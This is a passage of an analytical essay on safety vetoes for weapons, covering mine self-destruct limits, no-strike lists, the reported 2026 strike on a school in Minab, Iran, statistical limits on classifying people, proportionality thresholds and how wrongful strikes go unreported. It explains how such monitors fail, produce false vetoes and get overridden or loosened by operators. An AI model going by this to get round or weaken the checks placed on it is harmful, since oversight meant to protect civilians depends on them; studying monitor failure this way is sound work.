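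Treaties have long set time limits on weapons. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. Under the 1996 protocol on mines, at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. A manufacturer can check the one-in-1,000 limit on a test range, where about 3,000 mines without a failure would support it at 95% confidence.

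An area limit needs a little more care because it should apply to where the weapon lands. Suppose the orders confine a weapon to a square 5 kilometres on a side, the navigation error is at most 50 metres, and the weapon lands within 30 metres of its aim point. A monitor that accepts only aim points at least 80 metres inside the boundary keeps every impact in the square, but it rules out about 6% of the area as aim points. If jamming prevents the aircraft from determining its position, the monitor can refuse every attack.

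These vetoes do not protect a civilian inside the square, or one who steps on the mine on the tenth day. They protect civilians only where someone has made sure none will be present, as on a stretch of open sea that holds only warships. Wan and colleagues call this ruling out the dangerous situation by design. The people who draw the boundary then make the difficult judgement, and they can spend days on it instead of seconds.

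### Listed places

A no-strike list records places that the law of war or a commander's orders protect, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. The monitor compares the aim point with the coordinates on the list. It doesn't have to recognise anything, so the check is much like the one Auto GCAS makes against its terrain map.

The no-strike list has to be on board, though. US Central Command's investigation of the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without it, and the hospital was on the list. Designers could prevent that particular failure by blocking every weapon release until someone has loaded a current list.

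Keeping the list accurate is harder. Engineers can measure the errors in a terrain map once and allow for them for years, but a list of buildings goes out of date as buildings change use. Suppose one military building in 200 passes into civilian use each year. About 5 of every 1,000 targets would be wrong in year-old records, and about 49 in ten-year-old records. People also move in and out of buildings whose official use never changes, and no list of places records them.

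### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the account below relies on press reports, most of which cite unnamed officials.

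The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings in March. American forces were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the school building had once been part of it. Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still coded the building as a military target.

Anyone with recent satellite images could have seen the change. By 2016 a fence separated the building from the base. The newspaper's analysis found that the watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. According to a CNN report relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an image from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the school yard.

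The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story, attributes the claim in its title to several people familiar with the strike. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019 and that officials kept revalidating it. Former military leaders and other experts told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that military lawyers scrutinise such lists and that a site identified as a school would have been removed. The base next door would not have made the school a lawful target either, because a school near a military target remains a civilian site, according to a lawyer quoted in the Daily Herald.

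A veto that used the same records would have allowed the strike. Arkin's governor, for example, would have applied no prohibition because the records listed the target as a naval building.

A simpler rule might have worked. According to 袁, both of the military's target databases carried notices that the Iranian entries had to be updated before use. Staff under pressure to produce targets updated the mobile missile launchers and aircraft first, because these threatened American forces most, and left lower-priority sites for later. Senior commanders then went ahead with the old entries. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two sources told CNN the commanders did so for "expediency".

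A notice that a commander can ignore is only a warning, and pilots had shown long before that warnings achieve little. A veto on age would have blocked any target whose record was older than a set limit. This veto is easy to check because it needs only a date and a clock, even though it is hard to check what the building is. It must use the date of the latest image someone examined. If Kaine's account is right, the target could have been revalidated recently on evidence that was years old.

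An age limit would also have blocked many lawful targets, which the commanders presumably wanted to avoid. By O'Connor's count, more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But most of the blocked targets would have been low-priority fixed sites that could have waited for a fresh image.

Another reported fault is easy to test for. Bloomberg's sources said that the analyst recognised the site as a school in 2019 but entered the correction in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. This account comes from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a summary reposted on a web forum, so it is weak evidence about Minab. Still, a reviewer of any no-strike list can enter a dummy correction at the analyst's desk and time how long it takes to reach the weapon.

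How far AI contributed is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times notes that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. Officials told the newspaper in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report, but its headline overstates the finding. Also in September, Outlook India reported that Palantir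 said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A wrong entry would have misled people with or without software, as one did in 1999, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. But software can change how many entries lead to strikes before anyone checks them again. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian casualties, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

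### Status of persons

A list can't contain the people near a target, so the monitor has to classify them on the spot. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, though not the United States. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters, but may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Nobody may attack a person who clearly intends to surrender or is too wounded to fight, as long as that person doesn't fight on or try to escape. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, that person counts as one.

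A camera cannot see most of this. A fighter in ordinary clothes may look the same as a shopkeeper, and a wounded man in a ditch may look the same as one waiting to attack. A person's status can also change in a second, such as when he drops a rifle.

The inequality from Wan and colleagues puts a price on such look-alikes. Suppose the data from wounded fighters and from fighters lying in wait differ by a total variation distance of δ = 0.6. If designers accept 1% missed detection, meaning that the monitor would let the weapon fire on one wounded fighter in 100, then

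false veto ≥ 1 − 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.39

The monitor has to block at least 39% of the lawful attacks on fighters lying in wait, whatever software it uses.

How close a real monitor gets to 39% depends on the evidence. If 60% of the fighters lying in wait open fire, the wounded never do, and the two groups otherwise look identical, the monitor can allow attacks on everyone who is firing and on one in 100 of the rest. It then wrongly blocks attacks on about 40% of the fighters.

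Now suppose the only clue is whether a rifle is visible in the person's hands. One is visible for 80% of those lying in wait and 20% of the wounded, so the distance is again 0.6. But to spare 99% of the wounded, the monitor can allow an attack on only one in 20 of the people with a visible rifle, and it then blocks 96% of the lawful attacks.

The limit applies to pairs of situations that look alike and need opposite decisions. A tank column in an empty desert may look like nothing the law protects, so δ can be close to 1 there. But an enemy can deliberately lower δ by dressing as civilians or faking a surrender, a problem that does not arise with a terrain map.

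Even a good monitor produces many wrong vetoes if most proposals are lawful. Take 1,000 proposed attacks of which 50 are unlawful, and a monitor that catches 90% of the unlawful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It stops 45 unlawful attacks and lets 5 through. It also blocks 47 or 48 of the 950 lawful ones, so just over half of all its vetoes are wrong. The table shows what happens if the targeting software gets worse or better while the monitor stays the same:

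| Unlawful attacks per 1,000 proposals | Stopped | Let through | Lawful attacks blocked | Share of vetoes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 18% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 49.75 | 92% |

As the targeting software improves, the monitor looks worse to the people who use it. With 50 unlawful proposals, the veto cuts the unlawful share of attacks carried out from 5% to about 0.6%, but operators see only that most vetoes seem to be mistakes. If they overrode half the vetoes without being able to tell which were wrong, they would allow another 22 or 23 unlawful attacks and lose half the veto's benefit. Test pilots accepted Auto GCAS largely because it gave so few false alarms, and a veto based on status can't match that unless the data separate lawful from unlawful attacks well.

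The 5% in this example is optimistic. With δ = 0.6 and 10% missed detection, the monitor must block at least 30% of lawful attacks in look-alike situations. It can average 5% overall only if such situations make up no more than about a sixth of lawful proposals. That may hold in a war between uniformed armies in open country, but it is unlikely in a town where the fighters wear no uniform.

### Proportionality

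Some attacks on lawful targets are unlawful because of the civilians nearby. Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Applying this rule means comparing two forecasts that have no common unit. An engineer can estimate how many people a bomb will probably kill, but there is no agreed figure for how many civilian deaths the destruction of a radar station justifies.

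A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage against civilian harm differently. Better sensors would not settle their disagreement. Because the disputed cases have no accepted answer to compare a monitor's decisions with, nobody can measure its missed detections across them. In place of an accepted answer, Arkin's team used a table they made up for their demonstration.

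A monitor can still be useful without locating the exact limit. Suppose the lawyers and commanders studying a target would set the limit anywhere from 2 to 20 expected civilian deaths. If the monitor vetoes any attack expected to kill more than one civilian, it never allows an attack that any of them would call excessive, provided the casualty estimate is right. Control engineers reason the same way when they can't compute the viability kernel and use a smaller set they can prove is safe. The monitor will block some lawful attacks, but many of those can wait until the street is empty or be referred to a commander who takes responsibility for the decision.

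This argument is good when the attack can wait. It is weaker when delay gets people killed, for example when the target is a launcher firing rockets into a town. A cautious monitor that vetoes that attack protects the people beside the launcher but leaves the people in the town under fire.

A limit on expected civilian deaths depends as much on the estimate as on the threshold, and any error in the list of places carries over into the estimate. If analysts had estimated the harm at Minab from the record of a naval building, they would have expected few or no civilian deaths, and the strike would have been allowed under even the strictest limit.

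A numerical limit can also turn into a formality. In the 2003 Iraq war, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. According to press reports at the time, they proposed more than 50 such strikes, and the secretary approved them all. Staff may also treat a strike below the limit as lawful because it passed. A strike that kills 25 civilians to destroy a parked lorry is excessive by almost any standard, so a result under the limit should mean only that the strike did not trigger the monitor's veto.

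### Who finds out about a mistake

The developers of Auto GCAS could learn from every crash, because a crashed aircraft is missed within minutes and investigators can usually reach the wreck. A wrongful strike is harder to investigate because it happens on the enemy's territory, where the attackers may never go. The witnesses may be dead, and each side has reasons to blame the other.

Accounts of Minab differ even on the death toll, which ranges from O'Connor's 156 to the 182 that Cohen cites from Iranian state media. Minab should have been easy to check, because the victims were schoolchildren, the world's press was watching, and the United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawk missiles.

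American forces normally assess a strike in three stages. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two within a week, and that their findings indicated the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the imagery and intelligence to explain what happened. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it.

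An American official gave Cohen a different explanation, that the Pentagon's independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have happened at the same time. The investigator submitted findings in April, and Central Command kept them to examine them further. President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

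Less prominent strikes get less attention. The monitoring group Airwars counted about 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran but had difficulty establishing whether the United States or Israel was responsible, according to the Bloomberg summary that E. Pluribus Unum reposted.

Missing reports make a veto look better than it is. If investigators eventually establish one wrongful strike in five, the record for the earlier monitor, which lets 5 unlawful attacks through, will show one mistake on average. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it will show none, which would make the monitor appear perfect.

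False vetoes are easier to notice, at least when an enemy escapes and attacks again. A commander who adjusts the threshold in response to known mistakes will therefore hear about more attacks that the monitor should have allowed than attacks it should have stopped, and will tend to loosen the threshold. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

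Tests with known answers can fill part of the gap. A team can show the monitor staged scenes with actors, or recordings of past strikes that investigators have resolved, and count how often it permits an unlawful attack or vetoes a lawful one. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1% of unlawful attacks, the monitor would have to catch about 300 in a row, all different and all typical of the war in which the weapon will be used. Resolved strikes are a poor sample because the cases that nobody could resolve are probably the hardest.
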